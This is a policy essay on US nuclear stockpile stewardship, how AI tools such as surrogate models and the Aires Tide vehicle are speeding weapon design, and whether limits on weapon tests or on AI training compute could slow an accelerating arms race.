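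Critics of the US stockpile stewardship programme argue that it contributes to an arms race and violates the intent of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). In 1994 the official stewardship strategy stated that nobody was designing new weapons. By 2018 the Pentagon's nuclear policy had rejected a rigid rule against new nuclear capabilities, and the stewardship plan for 2025 included defining warheads for future threats. Rivals may respond with new weapons of their own. New designs could also increase pressure in the United States to resume testing, because officials might want proof that the designs work.

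Prager and Córdova Carrizales compare three scenarios:

| Scenario | Stewardship | Nuclear tests | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present policy | Yes | No | Feeds an arms race and encourages similar programmes abroad |
| Return to testing | None, or reduced | Yes | Probably worse, because other states would test too |
| Restraint in both | No | No | Most stabilising |

In practice they would accept a smaller programme that kept the weapons safe and secure but gave slightly less assurance that the weapons would work. A typical technical standard is 90 per cent confidence that a warhead's yield will be within 10 per cent of the intended figure. They consider such precision irrelevant to deterrence, since no enemy would gamble on thousands of American warheads failing.

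That argument is convincing about enemies, but under Clinton's safeguards, doubts among American officials could also lead to tests. A programme that reassures those officials therefore protects the test ban, even if Russian and Chinese leaders don't care about the last 10 per cent of a weapon's yield.

Prager and Córdova Carrizales also go too far in saying that stewardship yields more knowledge of nuclear explosions than detonations did. Stewardship has taught scientists much more about materials. Spaulding (2023), in *On The Future of Nuclear Testing in America*, explains that underground tests were poorly suited to studying microscopic details, which laboratory experiments can measure carefully. But only a full test shows whether all the processes work together in a particular weapon.

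The 2002 committee did not expect the new laboratories and computers to undermine the treaty, because it thought that even with them the United States could not certify new nuclear designs with its usual confidence. Spaulding, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, says the stewardship programme has since worked so well that the laboratories now rely on it for new designs too. Both views are plausible if the new warheads stay close to tested ones, as officials say the W93 will. The programme weakens the ban's restraint on such warheads, but not on radically new ones.

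### Whether the United States would have tested without it

Supporters of stewardship reply that the real alternative was a return to testing. The 1993 meeting supports them, since the directors stopped pressing for tests in exchange for resources. So does *Science Based Stockpile Stewardship* (Drell, Callan and colleagues, 1994), a report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on secret technical matters. It concluded that nuclear powers could accept a test ban only if they kept enough experiments and theory to find and correct flaws in ageing weapons. When the Senate voted against the treaty in 1999, one concern was whether stewardship would be good enough. Without the programme, the Senate would probably have been even more reluctant to accept a ban.

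This is a good argument for some kind of stewardship, but not necessarily for the programme the United States built. Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist who had long argued that the arsenal did not need tests, wanted the laboratories to replace ageing weapons with identical copies, which Gusterson compares to the Russian approach. American laboratories instead modify warheads as they refurbish them, which requires more simulation and more trust in the designers' judgement. Critics also questioned how thoroughly JASON had examined the alternatives. Mello (1995), in *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers*, pointed out that the government had not asked the group which projects were essential, and that many members had close ties to the Energy Department.

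JASON warned that other countries might view the programme as an attempt to develop "ever more sophisticated nuclear weapons". It thought less technologically advanced countries were most likely to suspect this, because they would find it harder to appreciate how much a lack of tests restricts designers. The group recommended declassifying as much of the work as possible and inviting foreign scientists to take part. It also opposed experiments with tiny nuclear yields, partly because these would help new nuclear states more than the United States.

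Drell and colleagues based this advice on an assumption that no longer holds, that American warheads would keep basically the same designs for perhaps more than a decade. They also wanted to avoid any impression that the programme would lead to new weapons for new missions. Openness could calm suspicions while the government had no such plans, but it is less useful now that officials publicly describe new warheads as one of the programme's purposes.

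### Does simulation freeze a lead?

American policymakers have cited their country's lead from past tests as an argument for the ban. The United States has conducted over a thousand tests, so it can check its simulation codes against many different explosions. India has conducted three tests and Pakistan two. Even with the same computers and equations, either country would have far fewer results for setting the adjustable numbers in its codes, and more of its designs would differ greatly from anything it had tested.

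Better computers most help the states that already have the most test data. American scientists can keep learning from a 1975 test by simulating it again with a better code, so a ban combined with simulation may widen their lead for a time rather than just freeze it. This adds to India's old complaint that the treaty was unequal. The advantage matters much less for simple weapons. Drell and colleagues noted that the first American bombs needed only about as much computing power as a 1994 hand-held calculator. Without any test data, the bombs' designers predicted the yields to within a factor of two.

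Britain shows that a state does not need a thousand tests of its own to rely on simulation. It conducted 45, most of them jointly with the United States. The War Zone's *How The U.K. Will Test Its New Nuclear Warhead Without Setting One Off* reports that Britain plans to develop its next warhead, the A21, with simulation and laboratory experiments. But Britain works closely with American weapon scientists, which other countries with few tests cannot do.

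China has conducted 45 tests and appears to be investing heavily in experiments that could improve its simulation codes. Satellite images reported in January 2025 show a large laser-fusion facility under construction at Mianyang in Sichuan. Its experimental bay is about 50 per cent larger than NIF's, although this does not prove that its laser is more powerful. The Chinese government has not announced the project. France opened a laser comparable to NIF in 2014.

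Prager and Córdova Carrizales cite the laser facility at Mianyang as a sign that stewardship can spread an arms race into the laboratory. China may also want to reduce the American lead without breaking the test ban, which would be better for other countries than a new series of explosions. The laser could also serve fusion-energy research, so the government's intentions can't be inferred from the building alone. Laser experiments would help Chinese scientists understand fusion and extreme temperatures, but they could not supply the data China lacks from tests of complete weapons.

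The American record is also deteriorating. JASON recommended a national archive of all past tests in 1994, as experienced designers began to retire. Fifteen years later the National Academies found enormous progress, but some notebooks were missing and some data were still in individual scientists' safes. The gaps were largest for early tests, which are especially valuable because more of them failed or gave unexpected results. Young (2019), in *Importance of Legacy Data to National Security*, warned that seismic records on old tapes and disks were decaying faster than those on paper. Seismic records probably matter more for detecting foreign tests than for designing warheads, but their decay shows that an archive can lose value through neglect.

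### Skills and surprises

Even a complete archive would leave out some of what designers know. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that weapon design depends on tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of it as knowledge that nobody has put into words and perhaps nobody can. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that if designers stopped practising for long enough, the world might partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons, because successors would have to relearn much of the skill.

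In The Independent, they described how the wartime physicists had underestimated this problem. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand people, many for engineering tasks the physicists had not foreseen.

The number of experienced designers fell quickly after the Cold War. Drell and colleagues counted 29 at Livermore in 1994, down from 50 five years earlier, and 26 at Los Alamos. A designer who was 30 at the last American test is now 64. Gusterson found that tests had served as an apprenticeship in which young designers learned whether their predictions were good. Stewardship experiments now partly fill that role. But in 1995 a senior designer told him that an inexperienced designer with a code was like a drunk driver, wrongly sure of their own judgement.

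MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is stronger for advanced weapons than for simple ones, as South Africa's untested bombs suggest. Supporters of a test ban could also use it to oppose stewardship's training role, since the laboratories are trying to preserve skills that a long pause in design might erode.

Past tests also produced results that experienced designers had not expected. A bomb tested at Bikini in 1954 was far more powerful than its designers predicted, and some American tests produced no nuclear yield. The 2002 committee reviewed the faults that opponents of a ban had cited as evidence that old weapons needed testing. Almost all of them either could be corrected without a test or came from weapons that had been tested too little during development. That is reassuring about the existing arsenal, but a new design with no nuclear tests would also have been tested too little.

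NIF is a more recent example of the risk of trusting codes in unfamiliar conditions. Its former director had predicted that by late 2012 it would achieve ignition, producing more fusion energy than the laser delivered. That year the Energy Department reported that NIF's experiments were releasing less energy than the codes predicted, and the facility did not achieve ignition until December 2022. Scientists could adjust the targets and fire the laser again during those ten years, but designers of a new warhead under a test ban could not detonate it to find errors in their code.

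## What AI has changed in weapon design so far

The American weapons laboratories are adding AI to the simulations and experiments they use in place of nuclear tests. AI has sped up parts of the design work, sometimes greatly. But the published gains come from computing and one demonstration vehicle, and no government has reported fielding a nuclear weapon sooner because of AI.

Much of the American work is part of the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to link the Energy Department's supercomputers, data and AI tools. According to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*, seven of its first 26 challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security. Some involve detecting attacks or tracing nuclear material, and others involve searching the records of old weapon tests, automating experiments, and speeding up the handover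 from weapon designers to factories.

### How AI enters the development cycle

A detailed simulation can take hours or days even on a supercomputer, so designers can try only a limited number of ideas. A surrogate model is a fast approximation of such a simulation. Scientists run the full simulation many times with different inputs and train a neural network on the results. The network can then estimate the answer for new inputs almost instantly. The Department of Energy's *AI* reports that surrogates have dramatically sped up simulations at NNSA, the agency that runs the weapons laboratories.

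Suppose one full simulation takes ten hours and engineers want to compare 100,000 versions of a part. Simulating them all would take a million hours of computing. The engineers could instead run 1,000 simulations to train a surrogate model, use it to pick the 100 most promising versions, and check those with full simulations. This would take about 11,000 hours, or about one-ninetieth of the time.

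A surrogate also reproduces the errors of the simulation it learned from. If the simulation is wrong about a design far from any past test, the surrogate will be wrong in a similar way. Surrogates therefore help most with variations on familiar designs.

AI can also choose which designs to try. Daniel Turner led work on a test vehicle called Aires Tide at Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons. In SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*, he describes connecting AI to the laboratory's simulation tools. If an engineer wants a structure that holds the payload in place without getting too hot, the AI runs the simulations, compares the results and offers several options.

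Language models extend this kind of search because they can read papers and write code. The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore described one such system, URSA, at a public event recorded in OpenAI's *Building the Future of AI* (2026). It surveys the scientific literature, proposes designs, tries them on surrogates and runs further calculations. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* describes AI agents that install, run and repair supercomputer programs while human experts check their work.

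3D printing expands the range of designs to search, because a printer can make shapes that conventional tools cannot. AI can also help inspect printed parts. Livermore researchers built a system that photographs each layer of a part during printing and measures small errors. They demonstrated it on a component too large for an ordinary CT scan.

The laboratories use commercial models as well as their own software. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that the weapons laboratories share. Bob Webster, the laboratory's weapons director, explained at a conference that staff wanted to ask the model questions that "you don't want to ask in the open" because it might get the answer right (Wilden, *At Nuclear Deterrence Summit, Lab Directors Frame Regulatory Reform*).

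In a fact sheet, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) proposes using its data from past weapon tests to build advanced AI models. This would add to the lead the United States already has from its many tests.

### Aires Tide

NNSA (2026) presented Aires Tide in June as the first tangible demonstration of Genesis. The 11-foot, cone-shaped vehicle is designed to measure the heat and vibration that a nuclear weapon would experience on its way to a target. It is not a warhead, and the laboratories do not plan to put it into production. NNSA said developing it was seven times faster and 15 times cheaper than with traditional manufacturing.

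Sandia National Laboratories' own account implies a smaller gain in speed. According to its *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, researchers designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months, from October 2025 to March 2026. This would normally take about two years, so the work was nearly five times faster (24 ÷ 5 = 4.8). A sevenfold gain would imply a normal time of 35 months. The fivefold and sevenfold figures may cover different stages of the work.

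AI's share of either figure is unknown. Engineers used AI tools to shape the internal structure, place components such as sensors, and improve the vehicle's resistance to heat and stress. They then printed the body in a nickel alloy as seven nested pieces in less than six days. Much of the saving probably came from the printer, since Turner said standard manufacturing "would take us forever". To isolate AI's contribution, the laboratories would have to compare Aires Tide with a printed vehicle designed without AI.

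The flight tests were modest. After wind-tunnel trials, the team dropped two smaller versions from a balloon about 32,000 feet (9,750 metres) above Utah in May 2026, and recovered one of them. Without air resistance, an object falling from height h reaches a speed of

v = √(2 × g × h)

A vehicle dropped from that height reaches about 440 metres per second. The warhead of an intercontinental missile re-enters the atmosphere at about 7,000 metres per second, 16 times as fast. The drops could test the vehicle's stability and instruments but could not reproduce the heat of re-entry.

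### Twenty times faster computing

In February 2026, the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against new nuclear weapons, wrote in *U.S. nuclear warhead agency to "go fast"* (2026) that Los Alamos and Livermore had both made warhead design computation 20 times faster. Greg Mello, a member of the group, had heard this at a conference in January. According to his earlier notes in the group's *Bulletin 373* (2026), Livermore attributed its gain to El Capitan, a new supercomputer, while Los Alamos expected a comparable gain from using AI with Venado.

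A first-hand account confirms that Livermore's figure is about hardware. Brad Wallin, who manages the laboratory's nuclear weapons programme, said in SIGNAL Media's *The LLNL Recruits Emerging Technologies for Nuclear Missile Modernization* that El Capitan is about 20 times faster than its predecessor, so designers can work through three-dimensional designs much sooner. The laboratory had not bought the machine for AI, and Wallin said the laboratory was "just jumping into" AI techniques. The Los Alamos claim would be better evidence of what AI can do, but it relies on Mello's notes, and he warned that exact quotations from the conference needed checking.

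Even a real twentyfold gain in computing would shorten a weapon programme much less than that. If a programme takes T years, including k years of waiting for calculations, and computing becomes s times faster, then

new duration = T − k × (1 − 1/s)

A hypothetical ten-year programme spends four years on design, two on testing and four on production, one after another. If calculations take up half the design time, running them 20 times faster would reduce the total to 8.1 years. An infinitely fast computer would reduce it only to eight. To finish in five years, managers would have to save at least three more years in engineering, testing and production. Designers might use the extra speed to study more designs instead of finishing sooner.

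In July 2026, NNSA announced two more supercomputers for Los Alamos, due in 2027 and 2028. Its administrator, Brandon Williams, made a bolder promise for them, saying they would help cut the time needed for discovery "from months to minutes". His statement is a hope about research on machines that do not yet exist, and it does not cover the time needed to build a weapon.

### Thirteen years, and a goal of five

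In *Remarks at SW21*, a May 2026 speech to weapons officials, Williams complained about how long recent programmes had taken. The table also includes the B61-13, a more powerful variant of the B61-12 bomb. The W88 programme upgraded a submarine missile warhead.

| Programme | Start | Production milestone | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| B61-12 | 2008 | First unit, 2021 | 13 |
| W88 upgrade | 2012 (development engineering) | Full-rate production, 2022 | 10 |
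| B61-13 | 2023 (announcement) | First unit, 2025 | About 2 |

The milestones differ, so the durations are only roughly comparable. The B61-12 and W88 programmes modernised existing weapons, so an entirely new warhead might take longer.

Williams blamed a cautious "stewardship mindset" for the long programmes, but factories were also a problem. Wallin said that under stockpile stewardship the country had invested much less in production than in scientific tools. Small parts can also cause long delays. In 2019 NNSA found that a commercial capacitor costing about five dollars might not last as long as the B61-12 and the upgraded W88 were meant to. Replacing it delayed both programmes by more than a year, which faster warhead calculations would not have prevented.

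NNSA has set up a Rapid Capabilities Team to cut the time needed to field a new weapon from ten or more years to five or less. According to Mello's notes, development would take three years and getting the weapon ready for use would take two more. Williams also said the team aims to provide two new nuclear capabilities by 2028. He did not identify them, and "capability" could mean anything from a new warhead to a modified bomb. The team had at most about two and a half years left when he spoke, so it would probably have to use designs close to existing ones or work that had already begun.

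Funding for such projects is growing. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*, reports that the administration requested $499 million for rapid and advanced capabilities in 2027, up from $305 million in 2026. A separate $100 million programme appears to involve three new weapons: one dropped from aircraft, probably to attack bunkers; one that may be for a new re-entry vehicle; and a future sea-based warhead.

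Williams said that NNSA would spend $600 million on AI in 2026. That equals about 2.5 per cent of the $24.2 billion Congress provided for nuclear weapons work that year, although some of the AI money may go to NNSA's other work. The spending figure does not measure how much time AI has saved.

### Why the B61-13 came early

NNSA completed the first B61-13 almost a year ahead of schedule, but neither Williams nor Mello credits AI. Williams credited managers who had told their staff to accept more risk. According to Mello's notes, the managers also skipped flight tests that NNSA would previously have required, because the new bomb is based on the well-understood B61-12.

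NNSA and the Energy Department are making many other changes at the same time. The department is reviewing about 80 of its orders, including rules on safety, construction and oversight. Los Alamos now runs its plutonium facility around the clock. The Los Alamos Study Group reports that the laboratory has raised its annual radiation limit for workers from one rem to five, the legal maximum. According to Wilden, the laboratory also widened the entrance to the facility from two lanes to five and cut waiting times by 60 per cent.

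Even so, officials did not expect Los Alamos to make 30 plutonium cores a year until 2028, two years after the legal deadline. A faster design tool cannot remove that delay unless designers use it to adapt a warhead to existing cores. If the United States is fielding weapons much faster by 2030, it will be hard to tell how much of the speedup came from AI and how much from new factories, looser rules and skipped tests.

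The laboratory directors expected weapons work to adopt AI more slowly than research would. Mistakes have serious consequences, secrecy rules complicate the use of new software, and tools that design nuclear weapons have no commercial market. Sharing design files between sites is another obstacle. It was one of the main difficulties with Aires Tide, and NNSA is still trying to solve it for warheads.

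### What still has to be flown

The directors said AI had not fundamentally changed the need to check simulations against experiments. They thought such checks might matter even more, because scientists have a poor understanding of how an AI model reaches its conclusions. With a conventional code, physicists can at least inspect the equations.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system* describes a rocket flight that recorded the aerodynamic loads that make the inside of a weapon vibrate. Engineers could then use measurements instead of estimates in their models. Cheap, quickly printed test vehicles could make such flights more frequent. In that case, AI would speed up weapon development partly by making tests easier rather than replacing them.

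Military aircraft can be designed quickly and still take years to become ready for use. Boeing and Saab relied heavily on digital models, though not mainly on AI, to take the T-7A training jet from concept to first flight in about three years. Boeing later reported that assembly hours had fallen by 80 per cent. The jet first flew in 2016. The US Air Force planned to have it ready for service in 2024 but later postponed this to 2027, partly because tests had revealed problems with the ejection system.

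Engineers also needed real flights to find out what to change in AI pilots. In 2022 and 2023 the American military research agency DARPA put AI in control of the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter. Within a year the AI had flown practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. DARPA reported that its teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. Engineers can improve software between flights, which makes this kind of development much faster than building a new airframe.

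### Russia and China

Outsiders know little about how Russian and Chinese weapon designers use AI. The American directors were "pretty sure" that other countries were working on systems like URSA, but this was a presumption. They also expected such work to become harder to follow, because a laboratory that uses AI to skip some research will leave fewer clues. In the past, for example, a country's research on heat-resistant materials might have suggested that it was developing a hypersonic weapon.

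One of the few figures from China comes from engineers at a naval design centre, who reported in 2023 that AI had completed a warship's electrical layout in a day. They said the task would take people nearly a year. The layout is only one part of the design, and a shipyard would still need years to build the ship. The Russian and Chinese governments have published no comparable figures for nuclear warheads.

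The directors concluded that the United States should push its own use of AI as hard as possible, partly to learn what others might be able to do. Their counterparts in Russia and China could reason the same way, and each country would then speed up in response to programmes it cannot see.

### A "capabilities race" or an arms race

Williams (2026), in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, calls the United States' competition with Russia and China a "capabilities race" centred on advanced science and manufacturing, and denies that it is an arms race. He argues that if the United States can quickly field a weapon tailored to each new threat, its rivals will gain little from novel weapons and have less reason to build them. In his May speech he said that only the United States had taken a long break from modernising its nuclear weapons after the Cold War.

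Williams told his audience in May that the United States should deliver weapons "at a pace that our enemies cannot hope to match", which is hard to distinguish from what Huntington called a qualitative arms race. He also justifies the American programme as a response to new Russian and Chinese weapons. His argument therefore depends on Russia and China holding back when the United States speeds up, although he wants the United States to speed up when Russia and China do.

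Williams could still be right if rivals decided they could not keep up. But Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, warns that a large lead in AI might let one nuclear power disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation. A government that feared this would have a strong reason to build more weapons, even less advanced ones.

Critics of NNSA's plans reject Williams's label. Nuclear Watch New Mexico states its view in the title of *Nuclear Weapons Issues & The Accelerating Arms Race* (2026). Mello writes that officials at the January conference themselves anticipated "two decades" of arms racing. He also objects that new weapons are entering development with "zero public and congressional debate". This is somewhat overstated, since Liang reports that Congress ordered NNSA to create a rapid capabilities programme. But Congress can approve a general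 programme without examining each weapon it produces.

Others want governments to tackle the AI and nuclear competitions together. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reports that Nobel laureates meeting in Rome in July called for a halt to both arms races. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) supports talks on nuclear risks and new caps on arsenals, but focuses mainly on AI in nuclear command and control. Williams considers weapon design a separate matter, because only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons. But even if humans make every launch decision, faster weapon design could still lead rivals to build more weapons.

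## Could testing limits slow an AI-accelerated weapons race?

If AI makes weapons much faster to design, tests will take up a larger share of the time needed to develop them. A limit on tests could then slow the whole race, but only if four premises hold:

- New weapons still need physical tests, even when AI does much of the design.
- Other countries can tell these tests apart from activities that the limit allows.
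- Rivals would accept the limit.
- They would not simply move their effort to weapons that the limit leaves out.

### Faster design and the number of tests

The formula T = D + n·c + P adds up the time for design (D), n tests of length c, and production (P). The hypothetical programme used earlier takes four years to design, needs six tests of four months each, and takes four years to produce. Suppose AI makes design ten times as fast, a generous assumption given the gains laboratories have published so far.

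| Programme | No quota | One test a year | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, six tests | 10 years | 14 years | 4 years |
| AI cuts design to 0.4 years, six tests | 6.4 years | 10.4 years | 4 years |
| AI also cuts the tests to two | 5.1 years | 6.4 years | 1.3 years |

If the programme needs six tests, the quota cancels all the time AI saves. The programme takes 10.4 years, slightly longer than it would with neither AI nor a quota. If AI also cuts the number of tests needed to two, the quota delays the programme by only about 1.3 years.

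Design time has no effect on the delay. A quota of one test a year stretches each test from c years to one year, so

delay = n × (1 − c)

The quota therefore slows a programme more when each test is quicker. If AI cut the time per test from four months to one, the six-test programme would take 4.9 years without a quota and still 10.4 with it. The quota has less effect when a programme needs fewer tests, so whether it could slow an AI-accelerated programme depends mainly on whether AI reduces the number of tests.

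AI might reduce the number of tests a new weapon needs. Engineers who can compare thousands of designs on a computer may bring a better one to the first test and learn more from the results. But the published gains are limited to computing and one demonstration vehicle, so they do not show whether a new warhead or missile would need fewer tests.

Weapons controlled by AI may need more real trials than older ones. *Technology, Arms Control and World Order* (2020), a policy brief by the German physicist Jürgen Altmann, points out that armies have few real battles from which an algorithm could learn. A program can master a game by playing millions of rounds under fixed rules, but military AI has to learn mostly from simulated battles, and planners cannot be sure that real ones would unfold the same way.

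A test quota would also influence which weapons engineers design. They would have good reason to use AI to search for variations on weapons they had already tested, because those need the fewest new tests. New weapons might then appear almost as often as before but differ less from the old ones.

### Telling a test from a permitted activity

Outsiders can usually detect a nuclear explosion or a long missile flight, but they cannot see what software the weapon used. Scharre and Lamberth note that a "smart" bomb may look the same as a "dumb" one. An air force could try out a new guidance program during a routine practice launch of an old missile, and foreign observers could not tell that the launch was a development test.

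Inspectors could examine the software, but a country could install a different version as soon as they left. Scharre and Lamberth point out that this would be far easier than secretly building more missiles. Altmann thinks verifying limits on such technologies would require extensive monitoring of data traffic and inspections at any time and place. Armed forces, companies and the public would all find that hard to accept.

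Scharre and Lamberth suggest limiting physical features that are hard to change, such as a weapon's size, endurance or payload. To prevent swarms of AI-guided drones, for example, governments could ban all small armed drones, including those that people steer. This would be much easier to check than a ban on testing the software, but armies would have to give up weapons that many of them already use. Governments could also regulate visible behaviour, such as how uncrewed ships act near other vessels, though a software update could quickly change that behaviour.

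### Why a rival might refuse

A quota would favour the country that needs fewer tests. Suppose two countries both use AI to cut design time to 0.4 years, but one needs two tests and the other needs six. Without a quota, their programmes take 5.1 and 6.4 years. With a quota of one test a year each, they take 6.4 and 10.4 years, so the gap grows from 1.3 years to four.

For nuclear warheads, the United States would probably have the advantage because of its many past tests, and China could object to the quota much as India objected to the CTBT. Negotiators could offer the less experienced country more tests, as the naval treaties gave navies different tonnages. But the leading country would then have to help a rival catch up. Altmann estimated in 2020 that the United States accounted for almost two-thirds of the world's military research and development spending, and wrote that it aimed to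 stay ahead.

Anna Péczeli of the Center for Global Security Research at Livermore describes two wider obstacles in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (2024): distrust among the major powers, and most countries' lack of political will to negotiate limits on new military technology. She thinks Russia and China are very unlikely to agree to limits while they believe they can outcompete the United States. Many military leaders also expect AI to be decisive, so they are reluctant to limit it.

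Agreement is easier when few countries have a weapon. Scharre and Lamberth observe that complicated rules have worked best in peacetime treaties between two countries, such as those on American and Soviet missiles. A limit on long-range missiles or anti-satellite weapons would still need only a handful of countries to be useful, while one on drones would need dozens.

### Where the effort would go

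A limit may only shift competition to other weapons, as the naval treaties partly did, and AI could speed up that shift. A laboratory can soon apply a general AI model to a different weapon, whereas a designer of battleship armour could not easily start designing aircraft. Factories, test ranges and trained crews would still take years to change.

Weapons development effort would be especially easy to shift into software, because outsiders can hardly detect software trials. But software cannot replace every weapon, since no computer virus can do the job of a nuclear warhead. Shifting effort can also be worthwhile. If a test limit moved money from a missile suited to a first strike into one that could survive an attack, both sides might be safer.

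That would benefit stability, but the race as a whole might continue at the same speed. Altmann, who favours early limits on new weapons, concedes that past limits did not slow the general advance of military technology. He thinks this was probably because governments that felt threatened cared more about their own strength than about cooperating on security.

### Five kinds of weapon

The premises hold best for nuclear warheads and worst for cyber weapons.

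| Weapon | Are physical tests needed? | Can outsiders see them? | Would rivals accept a limit? | Where could effort go? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads | Yes, for designs far from tested ones | Yes, except very small or muffled explosions | Most already refrain from testing | Missiles, fuzes and variants of old warheads |
| Long-range and hypersonic missiles | Yes, often many flights | Usually the flight, but not the software | So far, mainly notice of launches | Better guidance for existing missiles |
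| ASATs that hit satellites | Yes, at least a few | Yes, if the target breaks up | Some, but not China or Russia | Jamming, lasers and missile defence |
| Armed drones | Yes, but they are cheap and quick | Rarely as distinct from training | Unlikely | New software on the same drones |
| Cyber weapons | No | Almost never | Very unlikely | It would not need to move |

AI could weaken the test ban's restraint on **nuclear warheads**. If officials trust a model's predictions enough to deploy a design they would once have insisted on testing, the ban will restrain them less, whether or not the design is reliable.

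Missiles need more tests than warheads, so even a fairly loose quota could delay them. SALT II allowed designers up to 25 launches to settle the dimensions of a new ICBM. At ten flights a year, 25 launches take two and a half years. A limit of five a year would double that to five years.

Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Outsiders would probably find hypersonic cruise missiles harder to monitor than hypersonic gliders, especially over the testing country's own territory. A rocket launches a glider, and satellites can see the rocket's flame. The glider then re-enters the atmosphere far from its target and steers through the air for thousands of kilometres. A cruise missile has its own engine, flies below about 30 kilometres and may be launched from an aircraft.

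The timing of a test ban would also have mattered for hypersonic missiles. According to Altmann, the United States ended an early glider programme after tests in 2010 and 2011, and started new programmes in 2016. China had been testing gliders since 2014, and Russia deployed both types of hypersonic missile in 2018 and 2019. A test ban in 2016 would have stopped the new American programmes at the start, and one in 2020 would have preserved a Russian lead.

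An operator could test new anti-satellite (ASAT) software without creating any debris by sending it to a satellite already in orbit and using it during an inspection mission.

Armed drones can be tested in combat. Armies have recently used AI tools in the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). After an attack, engineers can check whether the drone found its target, change the software and load the new version onto the next drone. A limit on peacetime tests would not affect this cycle.

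A quota on trials would delay drones more than any other weapon if it could be enforced, but nobody could enforce it, because a drone trial looks like an ordinary training flight. A program that needs 100 one-day trials could finish them in just over three months without a quota, but would take about a century at one trial a year. Altmann suggests that inspectors may have to check a ban on autonomous weapons by investigating attacks afterwards. That might reveal forbidden use, but too late to prevent development.

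**Cyber weapons** need no test range. Programmers can try an attack on a private copy of the target's network. If they break into the real network to collect information, the intrusion also tests whether their method works. The Council on Foreign Relations guide *What Is Arms Control?* notes that countries have not yet reached international agreements on cyber weapons or hypersonic missiles.

### Notices of missile tests

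Governments that will not limit missile tests often agree to announce them. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1988 US-Soviet agreement to give notice of ballistic missile launches, which Russia and the United States still follow. Russia and China have a similar agreement, as do India and Pakistan. The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement with 145 members, extends the practice to many more countries, but China, North Korea and Pakistan have not joined. China did notify the United States and some other countries before it tested an ICBM over the Pacific in 2024.

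These notices are meant to keep anyone from mistaking a test for an attack. They do not slow missile development, because a government can test as often as it likes. They might make a later quota somewhat easier to negotiate, since each side would already have a record of the other's announced launches. Governments have largely returned to the position that the American Joint Chiefs of Staff took in 1960, accepting notice of tests but not limits on them.

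### Preventing weapons or managing competition

Altmann wants governments to act before dangerous weapons enter service. He proposes banning autonomous weapons and space weapons, withdrawing hypersonic missiles and restoring strict limits on missile defence. He also mentions proposals to ban tests of hypersonic missiles. A test ban would directly delay new models, although countries could keep and reprogram the missiles they already had.

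Altmann's main concern is that countries will have less time to make decisions in a crisis. A hypersonic cruise missile could cover 1,500 kilometres in 9 to 15 minutes, compared with about 80 minutes for an ordinary one. Autonomous weapons close to each other might have to react within seconds. His proposed bans would address these dangers even if innovation continued elsewhere, but he thinks the political prospects are poor. His plan depends on the United States giving up its pursuit of military superiority, and he hopes Russia and China would then join.

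Péczeli accepts that the major powers will keep competing. She argues that arms control should restrict the most dangerous uses of new technology, not its development. Several of her proposals involve tests or deployments, but few would slow either:

| Proposal | What it would restrain |
|---|---|
| A legal cap on hypersonic gliders | The number deployed, not their quality |
| Notice of missile tests and space launches | Surprise, not testing |
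| Russian observers at American interceptor tests | Nothing, but it could ease fears about missile defence |
| Zones around high-altitude satellites that others must stay out of | Close approaches, including practice for an attack |
| A promise not to launch cyber operations against nuclear command systems | One use of cyber weapons |

The observers would measure the interceptor's speed with their own equipment. Péczeli hopes this would convince Moscow that the interceptors in Europe are too slow to catch its long-range missiles. The test is useful here because it provides information, so a ban on testing would make the problem harder to solve.

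She also discusses export controls, which could delay an adversary's progress by denying it AI models, training data or specialised chips. They are her most direct proposal for slowing development, and the United States and its allies could impose them without the adversary's consent. Their own programmes could continue, however, so the controls might preserve a lead more than slow the race.

Péczeli thinks negotiators could start with weapons that governments have already decided not to pursue. One of her examples is the American promise not to conduct destructive anti-satellite tests. She thinks such agreements can discourage other countries from developing the weapons, though they would not slow the government that makes the promise.

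### A draft agreement to limit AI itself

Another approach would restrict the AI that speeds up weapon design and leave weapon tests alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that fears human extinction from AI far more capable than people. To halt progress towards such systems, the treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval from American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Sixteen H100 chips, a type common in AI data centres, would take about a week to reach the lower figure.

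The draft cites two precedents: the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests for setting a numerical threshold, and the Washington Naval Treaty for setting a limit below what countries already have. Scher and colleagues say that such precedents show an agreement is feasible, not that it will work. Better missile accuracy could make up for the yield limit, and better training methods could do the same for a cap on training. These methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. After three years, a model trained at the cap could match one that had originally needed about 27 times as much computing.

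Scher and colleagues try to close this gap by also restricting research into better training methods and more efficient chips. But the draft permits research on specific applications, including materials science and robotics, as long as it does not advance general AI.

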